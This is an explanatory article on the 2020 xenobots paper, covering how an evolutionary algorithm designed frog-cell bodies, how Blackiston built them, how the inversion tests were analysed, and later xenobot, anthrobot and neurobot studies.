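# The 2020 Xenobots Paper from Tufts and the University of Vermont

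## The paper, its authors and the problem it addressed

Xenobots are bodies of living frog cells, less than a millimeter across, whose shapes come from a computer search. They are named after *Xenopus laevis*, the African clawed frog whose embryos supply the cells. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues introduced them in January 2020 in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, which calls them "reconfigurable organisms." The team's program assembled simulated blocks of skin and heart muscle at random, then repeatedly kept the assemblies that traveled farthest and altered them. A microsurgeon then made copies of one of the best designs out of real skin and heart tissue. In a dish, the copies crept in the direction the simulation had predicted, but when turned upside down, most of them barely moved. Some other behaviors in the paper, such as carrying an object in a pouch,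 happened only in simulation.

The paper had four authors. Josh Bongard, who works on robotics, and Sam Kriegman, then his doctoral student, were computer scientists at the University of Vermont and designed the bodies in simulation. Douglas Blackiston and Michael Levin, biologists at Tufts University in Massachusetts, built and tested them, with Blackiston doing the microsurgery. Both belonged to the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts, and, according to the University of Vermont's announcement of the paper, Levin directed the Center for Regenerative and Developmental Biology there. All four planned the research and wrote the paper. Kriegman and Blackiston, whom the paper credits equally, did the experiments and analyzed the data.

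In the Scientific American video *These Researchers Used AI to Design a Completely New ‘Animal Robot’*, the authors date their collaboration to about 2017. They originally planned to borrow ideas from biology for more adaptable machines, not to make robots from frog cells. The Vermont group was simulating soft robots that could lose part of their body and deform to recover. Blackiston thought the simulated shapes looked like things one could make from frog tissue. Kriegman recalls more or less brushing the idea off, but Blackiston spent a week at the microscope and came back with one of the shapes in living cells. The team took about another year to show that the designs and the living copies matched well enough to defend in print.

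The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* received the manuscript on June 24, 2019, and published it on January 13, 2020. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored the work through its Lifelong Learning Machines program. The National Science Foundation also supported it, partly through a soft-robotics program, as did the Paul G. Allen Frontiers Group, which funds the Allen Discovery Center.

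### The gap in earlier work

Engineers mostly build with nonliving materials because these are easier to design with, manufacture and maintain. Living tissue can repair itself, unlike steel and plastic, but the same robustness makes it hard to engineer because it tends to resist new behaviors imposed on it. By 2019 there were several ways to make living things to specification, but Kriegman and colleagues considered each of them inadequate.

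Genome engineers had already rewritten the DNA of single-celled organisms. In 2016, for example, a US team reported a bacterium with a minimal synthetic genome. But this work gave no comparable control over the shape or behavior of a body with many cells. In the University of Vermont's announcement, Levin compared the problem to an ant colony, where someone who wanted an anthill with two chimneys instead of one would have no idea how to modify the ants.

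Organoids, small organ-like tissues grown in a dish, have many cells but largely shape themselves. The experimenter chooses the culture conditions but has very limited control over the resulting structure, and therefore over its function.

Bioengineers gained more control by growing muscle on artificial scaffolds of a precise shape. They used this method to make a swimming jellyfish in 2012 and a ray that followed light in 2016. Both machines copied animals that already swim. The authors' explanation was that builders had no way to predict how an arbitrary arrangement of muscle would move, so they stayed close to bodies they knew would work.

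The team used a search program to propose the arrangements and a simulation to make the predictions. The biological step was smaller than it may sound. In *Biological Robots*, a later essay by the same four authors (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2023), Blackiston calls the 2020 study comparable to the muscle-on-scaffold machines, with living tissue in place of the synthetic support. The biggest change was that the body plan came from a search program.

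### Evolving machines in simulation

The "AI methods" mentioned in the paper's abstract are an evolutionary algorithm, a search that scores many candidate designs, deletes the worse ones and replaces them with altered copies of the better ones. For example, suppose four random bodies, each made of a handful of blocks, are scored by how far they crawl in ten seconds, and they crawl 5, 3, 1 and 0 centimeters. The program deletes the bodies that scored 1 and 0. It then copies the two survivors and alters each copy at random, perhaps adding a block of muscle to one and removing a block of skin from the other. In the next round the survivors score 5 and 3 again, and the altered copies score 6 and 2. The program deletes the bodies that scored 3 and 2, and those that scored 6 and 5 become the parents of the next round. The best score has risen from 5 to 6, although the change was random and the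 programmer didn't work out beforehand which change would help.

This blindness distinguishes the method from the gradient-based learning that trains most neural networks, in which the program estimates which small adjustment should improve the score and then makes it. Kriegman (2020) draws this contrast in *Design for an Increasingly Protean Machine*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the xenobot paper with its supplement, and explains why robot designers accept the blindness. An evolutionary algorithm needs few assumptions about the machine and can change the number and placement of its parts as well as how they move, whereas most learning methods tune only the controls of a fixed body. The division is no longer strict. Kriegman describes a 2019 system in which simulated limbs learned by gradient methods when to attach to one another. Evolutionary search also suited a team that had to build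 the results from frog cells, because repeated searches produce many different designs that do the same job, and some of them will be easier to make than others.

The idea was a quarter of a century old. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) used a supercomputer to breed simulated animals made of jointed blocks. The creatures swam, walked and jumped, and in a companion paper of the same year, *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*, they fought each other over a green cube. Six years later, Lipson and Pollack, at Brandeis University, evolved simple machines of bars, actuators and artificial neurons in simulation, then made physical copies of the winners with a 3D printer, with almost no human intervention.

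After that, according to Kriegman, the field stalled. Over the next two decades very few groups tried to evolve physical robots, and virtual ones grew little more complex despite much faster computers. This is partly because a small change to a body can disrupt everything the body does. Adding a fifth rotor to a working quadcopter, for example, may make its old controls useless. A search that relies on small random changes then has few improvements to find.

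### Frog skin, yolk and two ways of moving

Embryologists call the pigmented end of a frog egg the animal pole and the yolk-heavy end the vegetal pole. An animal cap is the piece around the animal pole, which they cut from the embryo when it is still a hollow ball of cells. The fate of these cells is not yet fixed. *The Function of Heterodimeric AP-1 Comprised of c-Jun and c-Fos*, a study unconnected with xenobots, explains that the right chemical signal can turn them into nerve or into the precursors of muscle and gut. Without such a signal, they become skin. The cut piece heals into a ball, and some of its surface cells grow beating hairs called cilia, which can drive it through the water. Early tadpoles glide in the same way and, according to Kriegman's part of *Biological Robots*, at the same speed.

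The tissue also tolerates rough handling. *Tissue mechanics drives regeneration of a mucociliated epidermis*, which appeared the same month as the xenobot paper, reports that clumps of *Xenopus* embryo cells form a new ciliated skin within about a day. Biologists, who have worked with animal caps for decades, already knew all of this. Blackiston says so in *Biological Robots* and doesn't claim to have discovered anything about how the tissue moves.

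A xenobot has no mouth or gut, but it can survive for a while without food because each frog embryo cell starts with a share of yolk. The xenobots of 2020 could explore their dish for days or weeks on that supply, in a weak salt solution with no nutrients. Mammalian cells would have needed a special medium with nutrients, growth factors and a controlled level of carbon dioxide. The yolk supply is probably limited, though. In *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells*, a later study from Levin's group, Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025) point out that most of the yolk lies on the vegetal side of the embryo, so xenobots made from the animal side may have less of it. They also note that added glucose lengthens a xenobot's life considerably.

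Cilia were the obvious way to move the bodies, since animal caps grow them unprompted, and the team's first trial bodies moved by cilia alone. Cilia beat in waves across the skin and push water along, so the body swims. Heart muscle changes the shape of the body, and each contraction pushes the tissue against the floor of the dish, producing a slow walk or crawl. Cilia are much faster, and the team used them in its next study, *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, by Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues. For the 2020 paper, however, cilia were a problem, because every ciliated body moved once it was in the water, in unpredictable directions and at unpredictable speeds, and the flow of water around it was hard to simulate. A ciliated copy of a design might therefore seem to confirm the simulation just because it swam.

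So the team suppressed the cilia and relied on heart muscle, which a surgeon can put in a chosen place. To do this, they used a mechanism from normal skin development. *The role of nitric oxide during embryonic epidermis development of Xenopus laevis* describes how a cell that is going to grow cilia activates a receptor called Notch on its neighbors, which stops them from growing cilia too. This is why ciliated cells are scattered over a tadpole's skin. The team injected young embryos with messenger RNA for the active part of Notch. This switched on the stop signal throughout the tissue, so few or no cells could grow cilia and any movement had to come from the muscle.

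### Why a good simulated design may fail in the dish

Transfer means that the built organism behaves as the simulation predicted. It often fails, whatever the robot is made of. A simulator simplifies the world, and a search inside it will find whatever scores well there, including bodies that depend on the simplifications. Sims ran into something like this in 1994. His video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* comes with outtakes of creatures that met their goals by what he calls "unexpected methods of cheating".

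The xenobot team's first simulation did not match how living tissue behaves. The simulated bodies moved on dry land, and the program could tune the timing of every block of muscle. The winning designs moved in powerful leaps. Real frog tissue sinks in water and, at this size and strength, never left the floor of the dish. Blackiston also could not control when each patch of heart muscle beat. Living tissue causes other problems that printed plastic does not. For example, a narrow notch in the design closes up because the cells on either side stick together.

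Adding noise to the simulation is one way to find designs that are more likely to work in real tissue. If a simulated body still moves well after its muscle timing is randomized, its success does not depend on one exact rhythm, so the real tissue's unknown rhythm is less likely to stop it from moving. Kriegman and colleagues took this approach from 1990s work on evolved robots, which had found that resistance to noise in simulation was a simple and effective predictor of whether a design would transfer to reality. But noise protects only against the kind of error it imitates. Randomizing the muscle timing would not have revealed that the tissue could not jump, so the team had to observe real organisms and change the simulated world to match.

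The team's pipeline starts with an evolutionary algorithm that searches for bodies that travel far. A robustness filter ranks the best designs by how well they still move when their muscle timing is scrambled. A build filter then rejects any that Blackiston, the surgeon, could not make or that leave no room for other types of cell. Blackiston builds a design that passes both filters, and the team films the organisms and compares their paths with the simulated ones. Where the paths differ, the team corrects the simulation and searches again. They also adjust the surgery so that the next organisms match the model more closely.

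The title calls this pipeline scalable, but so far the computing scales better than the building. The program can test billions of candidates, given enough time on a supercomputer. Blackiston needs about four hours to make one xenobot by hand, and Bongard told Scientific American that the team would like a fabrication facility to do this instead.

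## How the computer searched for designs

The computer searched for designs in a grid of 448 locations, eight long, eight wide and seven high. Each location is either empty or holds a voxel, a small cube of simulated tissue. A passive voxel stands for skin and a contractile voxel for heart muscle. A finished xenobot has about 5,000 cells, so each voxel represents at least 11 of them, although the University of Vermont described the voxels as simulated cells.

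### From coordinates to a body

The program stores each body as a compositional pattern-producing network rather than a list of 448 entries. The network is a small set of connected formulas that calculates what belongs at each location in the grid. Its inputs are the location's three coordinates, its distance from the center of the grid and a constant. The connections multiply these numbers by weights, and the nodes add up the results and apply a simple function such as a sine or a square. The sign of the network's first output determines whether the location contains tissue, and the sign of the second determines whether that tissue is passive or contractile. Once the network has filled the grid, the program keeps the largest connected piece as the body and discards the rest.

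Suppose the first output is 0.5 − d, where d is the distance from the center on a scale from 0 to 1. It is positive wherever d is below 0.5, so the tissue forms a ball. If the second output is x − 0.5, and x runs from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, the right half of the ball is muscle. If a mutation changes the first formula to 0.5 − 0.8d, the output is positive up to a distance of 0.625, so the ball grows by a quarter in every direction. A program that changed one voxel at a time would need a long series of lucky mutations to enlarge the ball this way.

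Kriegman and colleagues chose this encoding because it tends to produce regular shapes, which help a body to move. But its smooth functions rarely produce sharp corners. When the team used it to evolve the shapes of seven letters, the square cutouts in E, B and S were difficult to produce. Frog tissue also rounds off sharp edges after surgery, so the bias did little harm here.

### Scoring and selection

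A physics engine called Voxelyze then simulates the body. It models neighboring voxels as joined by flexible beams, and calculates friction with the floor and collisions between body parts. The contractile voxels swell and shrink in a fixed rhythm, twice a second in the final version. This is open-loop control, meaning no sensor corrects the movement. Real heart muscle can only contract, but the team let the simulated muscle expand as well because this gave it more force.

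The program lets each body settle for one second, records its center of mass, and records it again ten seconds later. The score is the straight-line distance along the floor between the two points, √((x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²). A body that ends up three voxel lengths east and four north of its starting point scores 5 whatever route it took, and one that walks in a full circle scores 0.

A basic evolutionary search often gets stuck early. Near copies of one fairly good body fill the population, and the program deletes any new kind of body before it has time to improve. To avoid this, the team used age-fitness Pareto optimization, which also takes into account how long a lineage has existed. A run starts with 50 random bodies. In each generation, the program makes an altered copy of every body, and each copy inherits its parent's age. The program then adds one to all the ages and brings in one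 new random body of age zero. Of these 101 bodies, 50 survive.

One body outranks another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose body A comes from a lineage 400 generations old and travels six body lengths, B is 3 generations old and travels two, and C is 10 generations old and travels one. B outranks C because it is younger and travels farther. A travels farther than B but is older, so it does not outrank B, and B's lineage gets time to develop. The team added a third criterion, the number of contractile voxels, which favored bodies with less muscle.

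After 1,000 generations, the program took the fastest body as that run's champion. The team did 100 runs from different random starting points, which gave them 100 champions. Each run scored 51 new bodies per generation, about 51,000 in total, and took 18 to 22 hours on a machine with 24 processor threads. On a single machine, 100 runs in a row would take 75 to 92 days, which is consistent with the University of Vermont's account of "months of processing time" on its supercomputer cluster, Deep Green. Much of the delay came from the simulator, which updated the voxels one after another. The group later released voxcraft-sim, a faster simulator that updates them in parallel on a graphics processor. It can be downloaded from the group's page *Reproduce our work*.

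### How much of the space the search could cover

Each location has three options, so a 2×2×2 grid, which has eight locations, allows at most 3⁸ = 6,561 designs. In grids this small, the team could find the best possible body by testing every design, then check whether the evolutionary algorithm found it too. They repeated the test with five random patterns of muscle timing.

| Grid | Locations | Possible designs | Designs scored per run before the algorithm had found all five best bodies |
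|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2×2 | 8 | 6,561 | 9,129 |
| 3×2×2 | 12 | 531,441 | 4,284 |
| 3×3×2 | 18 | 387,420,489 | 113,628 |
| 8×8×7 | 448 | about 5.6 × 10²¹³ | best body unknown |

These counts include many duplicates, such as the same body in a different corner of the grid. In the smallest grid, the algorithm was no better than trying everything, since it scored more bodies than there are designs. It was more efficient in the larger grids. In the 3×3×2 grid, it needed to score only about one body for every 3,400 possible designs. The team could not go further because even a 3×3×3 grid has 7.6 trillion designs.

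The full grid is vastly bigger than the 3×3×2 one, yet each run on it scored fewer than half as many bodies as the 3×3×2 test needed. The 100 champions therefore very probably didn't include the best possible body. That didn't matter much, since the team only needed a body that moved well and that Blackiston could make.

### The first pass and its failure

In the first round, the program had too much freedom. The simulated muscle beat five times a second, and another network set each voxel's phase offset, or how far its beat was shifted from the common rhythm. The program could therefore evolve perfectly timed waves of contraction that ran through the body.

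All 100 champions were made entirely of muscle, even though one of the selection criteria favored having less of it. If the program can time every voxel exactly, passive tissue probably adds weight without helping the body move. Many runs also converged on similar shapes. These champions were the leaping bodies that frog tissue could not imitate, and on average they spent 47% of each stride completely off the ground.

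The team then cut the simulation's gravity from 9.81 to 0.1 meters per second squared to imitate buoyancy, and added water drag to every exposed voxel face. Partly because momentum is hard to simulate accurately, they slowed the beat to twice a second, which is closer to the heart tissue's rate of about once a second. They also halved the stiffness of the tissue and made the voxels five times longer, which let the simulator take longer time steps and saved a great deal of computing time.

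The most important change was to keep timing fixed within each lineage. Whenever a new random body entered the population, the program drew a random phase offset for each of the 448 locations. All descendants of that body inherited the same offsets, and mutations could change only the placement and type of tissue, so a descendant that traveled farther than its parent must have done so because of its body.

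In the second pass, the champions were on the ground for an average of 93.3% of the evaluation, compared with 52.7% in the first. They were also slower, more varied in shape and more likely to contain passive tissue. The team made all the changes together, so it is unclear from the result how much each one contributed. Ground contact was one of the mismatches the team had set out to correct, and the higher figure shows that the correction worked. Living copies were still needed to test whether the simulation was now realistic enough.

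### How a body can compensate for random timing

Muscle with random timing could move a body steadily in one direction partly because the timing was random only within limits. The offsets lay between −π/2 and π/2, where a full cycle is 2π, so each voxel could beat at most a quarter of a cycle early or late. At two beats a second, that is an eighth of a second. The average of the cosine over this range is 2/π, or about 0.64, so a large patch of muscle with such offsets swells and shrinks as a whole with about 64% of the strength it would have if all its voxels beat together. Most of the individual differences in timing cancel out in a patch of twenty voxels, but not in a patch of one or two.

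Randomly timed contractions don't by themselves move a body in any particular direction. A symmetrical body would push equally hard both ways and stay where it was. If the muscle sits mainly at one end, or the body grips the floor better at the front than at the back, each contraction moves it slightly in the same direction. Selection for distance favored bodies with this kind of asymmetry. Kriegman and colleagues call them "derandomizing morphologies", because the arrangement of skin and muscle turns irregular contractions into regular movement. The design the team eventually chose to build supports this explanation. When they turned it upside down in the simulation, it traveled much less far, although it had the same muscle and equally random timing.

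### Choosing run 52

Because the offsets were fixed within a lineage, a lineage could adapt its body over hundreds of generations to the one random pattern it had inherited, and it might then fail with any other. The robustness filter tested for this. The program made 20 copies of each champion and shifted the phase offset of every contractile voxel by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.4π (a fifth of a cycle, or a tenth of a second), which was enough to scramble the original pattern. It then ranked the champions by the average speed of their altered copies.

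The build filter applied three conditions to the designs in order of this ranking. First, the top and bottom layers of a design each had to be a single type of tissue, because Blackiston stacked the tissue in layers. The program could rotate a design to meet this condition.

The second condition ruled out narrow gaps, which living tissue tends to close. The team cut smaller and smaller notches into balls of frog tissue and found that those at least 100 micrometers wide, about 12% of a xenobot's length, stayed open for five days or more. In a body eight voxels long, one voxel is 12.5% of the length, which is right at the limit, so the filter required gaps to be at least two voxels wide.

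The third condition was that no more than half of the body could be muscle. Heart muscle uses a lot of energy and would shorten the organism's life. The team also wanted to leave room for a payload or other cells, such as sensory cells, that later designs might need.

The 14 most robust champions each failed at least one of three conditions. Twelve had too much muscle, ten had gaps that were too narrow, and four had the wrong layers. The champion of run 52, ranked 15th, was the first to meet all three. It was mostly passive tissue, and under random timing it moved faster than the average of the other 99 champions.

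Blackiston could have built more robust bodies than run 52, however. The champions in second, fourth and sixth place had layers and gaps he could have made, and the team rejected them only because they had too much muscle. It wanted to limit muscle to save energy and leave space for tissues that no xenobot yet contained.

### Gradient descent, then and later

The team also tried gradient descent on the same problem. A number at each grid location determined whether it was empty, passive or contractile. The program sampled many bodies, scored them, and used the scores to estimate how to adjust the numbers. The resulting body moved at 4.6 body lengths a minute, slower than the evolved ones, and failed all three conditions of the build filter. The method found the best body for only two of the five timing patterns in the 2×2×2 grid and for none in the larger test grids. When restarted regularly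 from a new random body, it found the best body for four patterns in the 2×2×2 grid and one in the next size up, but still none in the 3×3×2 grid.

This is weak evidence against gradient methods in general. The team had long experience with their evolutionary algorithm but left most of the gradient method's settings at their defaults. The gradient method also had to adjust each location separately, while the evolutionary algorithm used the pattern-producing network. Failing the build filter is also weak evidence, since the 14 most robust evolved champions failed it too.

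Three years later, Kriegman and Bongard helped develop a gradient method that worked. *Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023) used a differentiable simulator, which calculates how a small change to any part of the body would affect the distance traveled. The program started with a flat rectangle containing 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle placed at random. After each simulation, it moved and resized the holes and moved the muscle in the direction that should increase speed. Within ten simulations, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, the design went from almost no movement to half a body length per second. The group cast the result in silicone with air-driven muscle, and it walked faster than a silicone copy of an unoptimized design. Matthews and colleagues called evolutionary search inefficient because it spends most of its effort on dead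 ends. They also acknowledged that following a gradient leads to a good design near the starting point and is unlikely to find the best one overall.

Kriegman's laboratory, now at Northwestern University, has since tried several alternatives to blind mutation. In *Reinforcement learning for freeform robot design* (2023), Li, Matthews and Kriegman trained a neural network to build a body in 100 steps by adding or removing small bundles of voxels. The network learned from the distance each finished body traveled, so its changes became less random during training. These robots existed only in simulation, and their muscle still followed a fixed rhythm.

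The group still uses evolution, but the search now works on compressed descriptions of designs. In *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots*, Li, Kong and Kriegman (2025) object that pattern-producing networks make it hard to meet basic requirements, such as keeping each bone in one piece. They trained a neural network on artificial examples of valid bodies with bones and soft tissue. It learned to compress a grid of 64×64×64 voxels into 512 numbers, and an evolutionary search then looked for good combinations of those numbers. In *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) used a similar compression to describe each arrangement of robot legs with eight numbers. This made good designs easier to find but made some designs unreachable. The team could not find a combination that reproduced a four-legged robot they had designed by hand.

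The newer robots also have controllers that respond to sensors, so a new body may need a new controller before anyone can judge it fairly. The xenobot search did not have this problem. In *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining*, Strgar and Kriegman (2025) first trained a single controller on more than 10 million different bodies, using gradients from a simulator. An evolutionary algorithm could then change the bodies and immediately measure which changes helped. When they trained the controller and evolved the bodies together from scratch, the bodies became near copies of one that was easy to steer. In *ECo-MoE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead divided the controller into specialized parts, so that a new kind of body could rely on some parts without disrupting the others.

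The group's most recent system, described in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), combines most of these ideas. It evolved robotic hands in a compressed space of designs and trained a controller for each one by reinforcement learning. The researchers then printed the best hands in plastic. One hand with two working fingers turned unfamiliar objects almost twice as fast as the best earlier evolved design. The program also rejected any body too small for its motors during the search. The xenobot pipeline applied its build filter only after the search, which eliminated most of the best candidates. Manufacturing remains difficult for gradient methods too. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of differentiable simulators, lists manufacturing tolerances and all-or-nothing choices, such as which material to use, among the open problems.

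All of these later robots are simulated or made of artificial materials. In their recent work on xenobots, Bongard, Blackiston and Levin have turned from designing the body to influencing an existing one. Le, Blackiston and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Controlling Biology with Language*, analyzed 155 recordings of xenobots that had received a single electrical pulse. The xenobots stopped after long pulses and kept moving after short ones, sometimes faster, but the length of the pulse did not affect which way they turned.

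## How the organisms were built and what the tests showed

Blackiston used two methods to build a design from living tissue, one slow but fairly precise and the other fast but rougher. Both ended with carving the tissue by hand under a microscope.

In the slow method, he cut animal caps from frog embryos and soaked them for five minutes in a solution without calcium, which the cells need to stick together. The outer layer of each cap stayed whole, and he discarded it. The rest came apart into loose cells. He pooled the cells from five caps in a small hollow, where they stuck together again and formed a ball within a day. If the design included muscle, he put heart-forming cells and skin-forming cells into the hollow in layers. Two days later he carved the ball with forceps and an electrically heated wire 13 micrometers thick. The carving took about three hours and, according to Kriegman,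 removed about half of the ball's roughly 10,000 cells.

In the fast method, Blackiston kept the tissue in one piece. The team injected one batch of four-cell embryos with messenger RNA that stops cilia from forming. A second batch carried messenger RNA for a red fluorescent protein. Both batches then grew for a day, the red one at a warmer temperature. Frog embryos develop faster when warmer, so the red embryos already had a patch of tissue that would become the heart, while the cooler ones were still young enough to supply animal caps. Blackiston placed a red heart patch between two of these caps, let the stack heal for an hour and carved it. The red glow later showed where the muscle was.

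The fast method placed the muscle less accurately because Blackiston could not control how many cells went into each layer. But it produced about ten times as many organisms in the same time, so the team used it for the movement tests.

### How closely the bodies matched the design

The team measured how closely a built organism matched its design by making a body with green skin and red muscle and photographing it from four angles. A program rotated the simulated design to find the view that best fitted each photograph. For every point of skin or muscle in one image, it found the nearest point of the same tissue in the other, and took the largest of these distances as the error. The average error over the four photographs was 323 micrometers, or 38% of the body's largest diameter, which is about three voxels in a body eight voxels long.

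This measure is strict, because one misplaced piece of muscle can determine the score even if everything else fits. However, the team used the slow method to build the body in the photographs and the fast method to build the organisms in the movement tests, so the tested organisms probably matched the design less well.

The muscle also behaved differently in the living bodies than in the simulation, where its contractions were randomly timed. Kriegman and colleagues report that the heart cells synchronized their contractions on their own, which made the bodies move better. The tests in the dish therefore could not show whether the shape would have worked with random timing.

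### The inversion experiment

The team built six organisms to the run 52 design, with their cilia suppressed. In each trial, the team put an organism on the floor of a dish, filmed it for ten minutes and traced its path with tracking software. Three organisms had five upright trials each. The other three had four each, because the recording equipment failed once for each of them, which left 27 trials. For comparison, the team simulated the design 25 times for one minute each, scrambling the muscle timing every time.

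The team first tested whether the organisms moved in the direction the simulation predicted. They divided the possible directions into forward, backward, left and right, and counted only forward as a success, so an organism moving at random had a one in four chance of success. Repeated trials of one body are not independent, so Kriegman counted the six bodies rather than the 27 trials. All six went forward, but one barely moved, and the team conservatively counted it as a failure. The probability that at least five of six bodies would go forward by chance is (18 + 1)/4⁶ = 19/4,096, or about 0.005, which the paper reports as *P* < 0.01. The result is sound, but the prediction was coarse, since any direction within the correct quarter of the circle counted as a match.

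The team then turned the organisms upside down and ran another 22 trials. This kept the same cells and beating muscle but changed which surface touched the floor. Only one of the six organisms moved forward appreciably when inverted. Its muscle probably lay closer to its back than in the others, so that its upper surface also flexed a little. Inversion also significantly reduced the distance traveled in simulation (*P* < 0.001). If the organisms had been drifting on a current, or if any lump of beating heart tissue crept along, they should have traveled about as far either way up.

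The paper reports *P* < 0.0001 for the living organisms, but this overstates the evidence because the team treated repeated trials of the same body as separate observations, which they had chosen not to do for direction. Four organisms had five inverted trials each. The other two had only one each, because they hardly moved and the team had limited time for motion tracking, and the test paired that one result with every upright trial of the same body. With one pair of results per body, the lowest possible *P* value would be 2/2⁶, or about 0.03, which is the chance that all six bodies would differ in the same direction if being upright made no difference.

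Five of the six bodies moved well upright, and at most one of those also moved well upside down, so at least four behaved as the simulation predicted in both positions. This is unlikely to have happened by chance.

The experiment compared one design only with itself, inverted. The team reported no comparison with a randomly carved body containing the same amount of muscle, which would have shown how much the computer search contributed. Inversion also moves the shape and the muscle together, so the test can't separate their effects. On their page of images, Blackiston and Kriegman show living L-shapes, a pyramid and several four-legged bodies, and state that they built five of the 100 blueprints. But only the design from run 52 went through these trials, and the paper claims successful transfer for "at least one design."

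The team also did not test whether the organisms moved as fast as the simulation predicted. Such a test could have given a different result. With silicone robots, Kriegman found that simulation and reality differed slightly in how far the robots ended up from their starting point, but much more in their velocity.

### What happened in the dish and what happened only in simulation

The team studied several behaviors besides walking and saw some of them in living organisms, but often in bodies that differed from the six in the main experiment.

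| Behavior | In simulation | In the dish | Cilia on the living bodies | Shape of the living bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Yes | Yes | Suppressed | Run 52 |
| Colliding and circling in pairs | Yes | Yes | More pronounced with cilia | Design not named |
| Gathering debris | Yes | Yes | Probably present | Described as computer-designed, but design not named |
| Closing a wound | Not simulated | Yes | Suppressed | Design not named |
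| Pushing a target object | Yes | No | | |
| Carrying an object in a pouch | Yes | No | | Body with a hole, built without muscle |
| Throwing an object | Yes | No | | |

For the debris experiment, the team covered the floor of a dish with particles of carmine, a red dye, and put 10 to 15 organisms in the middle. Within an hour the organisms had moved some of the dye, and after a day there were piles of it. In a dish without organisms, the dye did not gather. A photograph of the organisms' tracks through the dye was among *Nature*'s best science images of January 2020.

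The organisms clearly made the piles, but may have done so simply by moving around. They probably had cilia, since Kriegman and colleagues cite the images of this experiment when they describe bodies with intact cilia getting entangled and changing partners. It is less clear that a computer designed their shape. Blackiston and Kriegman call them computer-designed organisms in their captions, and Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues call them "AI-designed" in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), but neither source identifies the design. The ciliated bodies Blackiston made in the preliminary work were plain spheres. The experiment didn't compare shapes, so it can't show that computer design helped the organisms gather debris.

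The wound experiment used week-old organisms without cilia. The team tore them with forceps and filmed them for ten minutes. Every organism closed its wound and survived to the end of the experiment. This ability came from the skin itself, as no one had selected the designs for repair. A carved notch, however, stays open for days. Kriegman explains that carving removes tissue over a longer period, which physically keeps the gap from closing, and that the cells are still developing at that stage. A week-old organism has fully formed skin, which normally closes wounds.

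The team selected bodies for pushing only in simulation. The program scored each body by how far it moved a small block, and in some of the 16 runs the bodies evolved a notch in one corner that held the block in place. The team gave each body 30 seconds instead of 10, because in a short trial a body could score well just by falling onto the block and knocking it forward.

Some of the bodies that had evolved to travel far had a hole through the middle, which reduced drag, and the team realized that the hole could also hold cargo. Blackiston built a living body with such a hole but no heart muscle, so it showed only that the shape was possible. The team then ran simulations that rewarded bodies for carrying an object. The first version ended a trial if the object touched the floor, but the object was so light in the simulated water that the program often failed to detect the contact, so most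 of the winning bodies pushed or dragged it. The team fixed this by requiring tissue all around the object, and a later search produced bodies that carried it in a closed pouch.

The designs for throwing were further from anything Blackiston could build. No design threw the object until the team restored precise control of muscle timing and rewarded a large surface area, which encouraged limbs. Three of five runs then produced bodies that threw it. These bodies failed the build filter because they were made entirely of muscle, and they depended on timing that living heart tissue was unlikely to reproduce.

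### Later xenobots and Anthrobots

In *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* (2021), Blackiston and colleagues let the cilia grow. The cells formed swimming bodies on their own, without carving, scaffolds or gene editing. These xenobots healed after damage and showed group behavior, and a light-sensitive protein in them could record exposure to a particular wavelength. The team used a computer to model swarms and to evolve, in simulation, shapes that gathered particles better.

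In the team's other 2021 study, Kriegman and colleagues replaced the particles with loose frog cells. They left 12 ciliated spheres overnight in a dish with about 60,000 cells. As the spheres swam, they pushed some of the cells into piles. Over five days, piles of at least 50 cells could grow into new ciliated spheres that also swam. Without the parent spheres, no offspring formed at any cell density the team tried. The team called this kinematic self-replication, meaning that the parents made copies by moving material together rather than by growing and dividing.

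The spheres did this unaided, but they produced only one generation in four of five trials and two in the fifth. The offspring became smaller each time until they could no longer swim. They also depended on the researchers, who moved them to a new dish, washed away leftover cells and supplied fresh ones for each round.

An evolutionary algorithm then searched for a parent shape that would keep the process going longer, and found a C-shaped body whose narrow mouth could catch and push loose cells. Blackiston carved this shape from living tissue. In three trials, the C-shaped parents produced two, three and four generations, although a fungal infection ended the first trial early. The average rose from 1.2 generations to 3 (*P* = 0.019). The offspring were still spheres, so the computer designed only the first parents. Unlike the 2020 walking experiment, this study compared the computer's shape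 with the one the cells form by themselves, though the samples were small. The same paper's forecast that such swarms could assemble electrical circuits came entirely from simulation.

*Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* introduced anthrobots, similar moving bodies made from human cells, in 2023. The cells come from adults rather than embryos, and they build the bodies themselves. The result suggests that frog embryo cells are not the only ones that can form a moving body, but it does not test computer design.

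In more recent work, Pai and colleagues compared gene expression in unsculpted, unengineered xenobots with that in frog embryos of the same age. It varied more among the xenobots than among the embryos. Vibration also changed how the xenobots moved, though the group tested only seven of them.

Levin's group has since added nerve cells, though not to a computer-designed body. In *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) kept cells from animal caps apart for three hours, which is long enough to make them develop into nerve cells. They put clumps of these cells into a fresh cap before it closed into a ball. The cells grew into active neurons with branches reaching toward the skin, in a different pattern in every "neurobot." Genes involved in nervous system development became more active, as did some linked to vision.

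The neurobots took more complex paths than xenobots without neurons (*P* = 0.039), but they did not travel farther or faster on average. Haleh Fotowat, the study's first author, says in the Wyss Institute's *Toward autonomous self-organizing biological robots with a nervous system* that adding a nervous system reshapes both the form and function of the bodies. The evidence is stronger for form, because neurobots were larger and longer than ordinary xenobots, while control bodies implanted with cells that had not become nerve cells were not. The control bodies' paths also became somewhat more complex, though the increase was not statistically significant. Fotowat and colleagues conclude from this increase that at least part of the change in movement had causes other than nerve signals.

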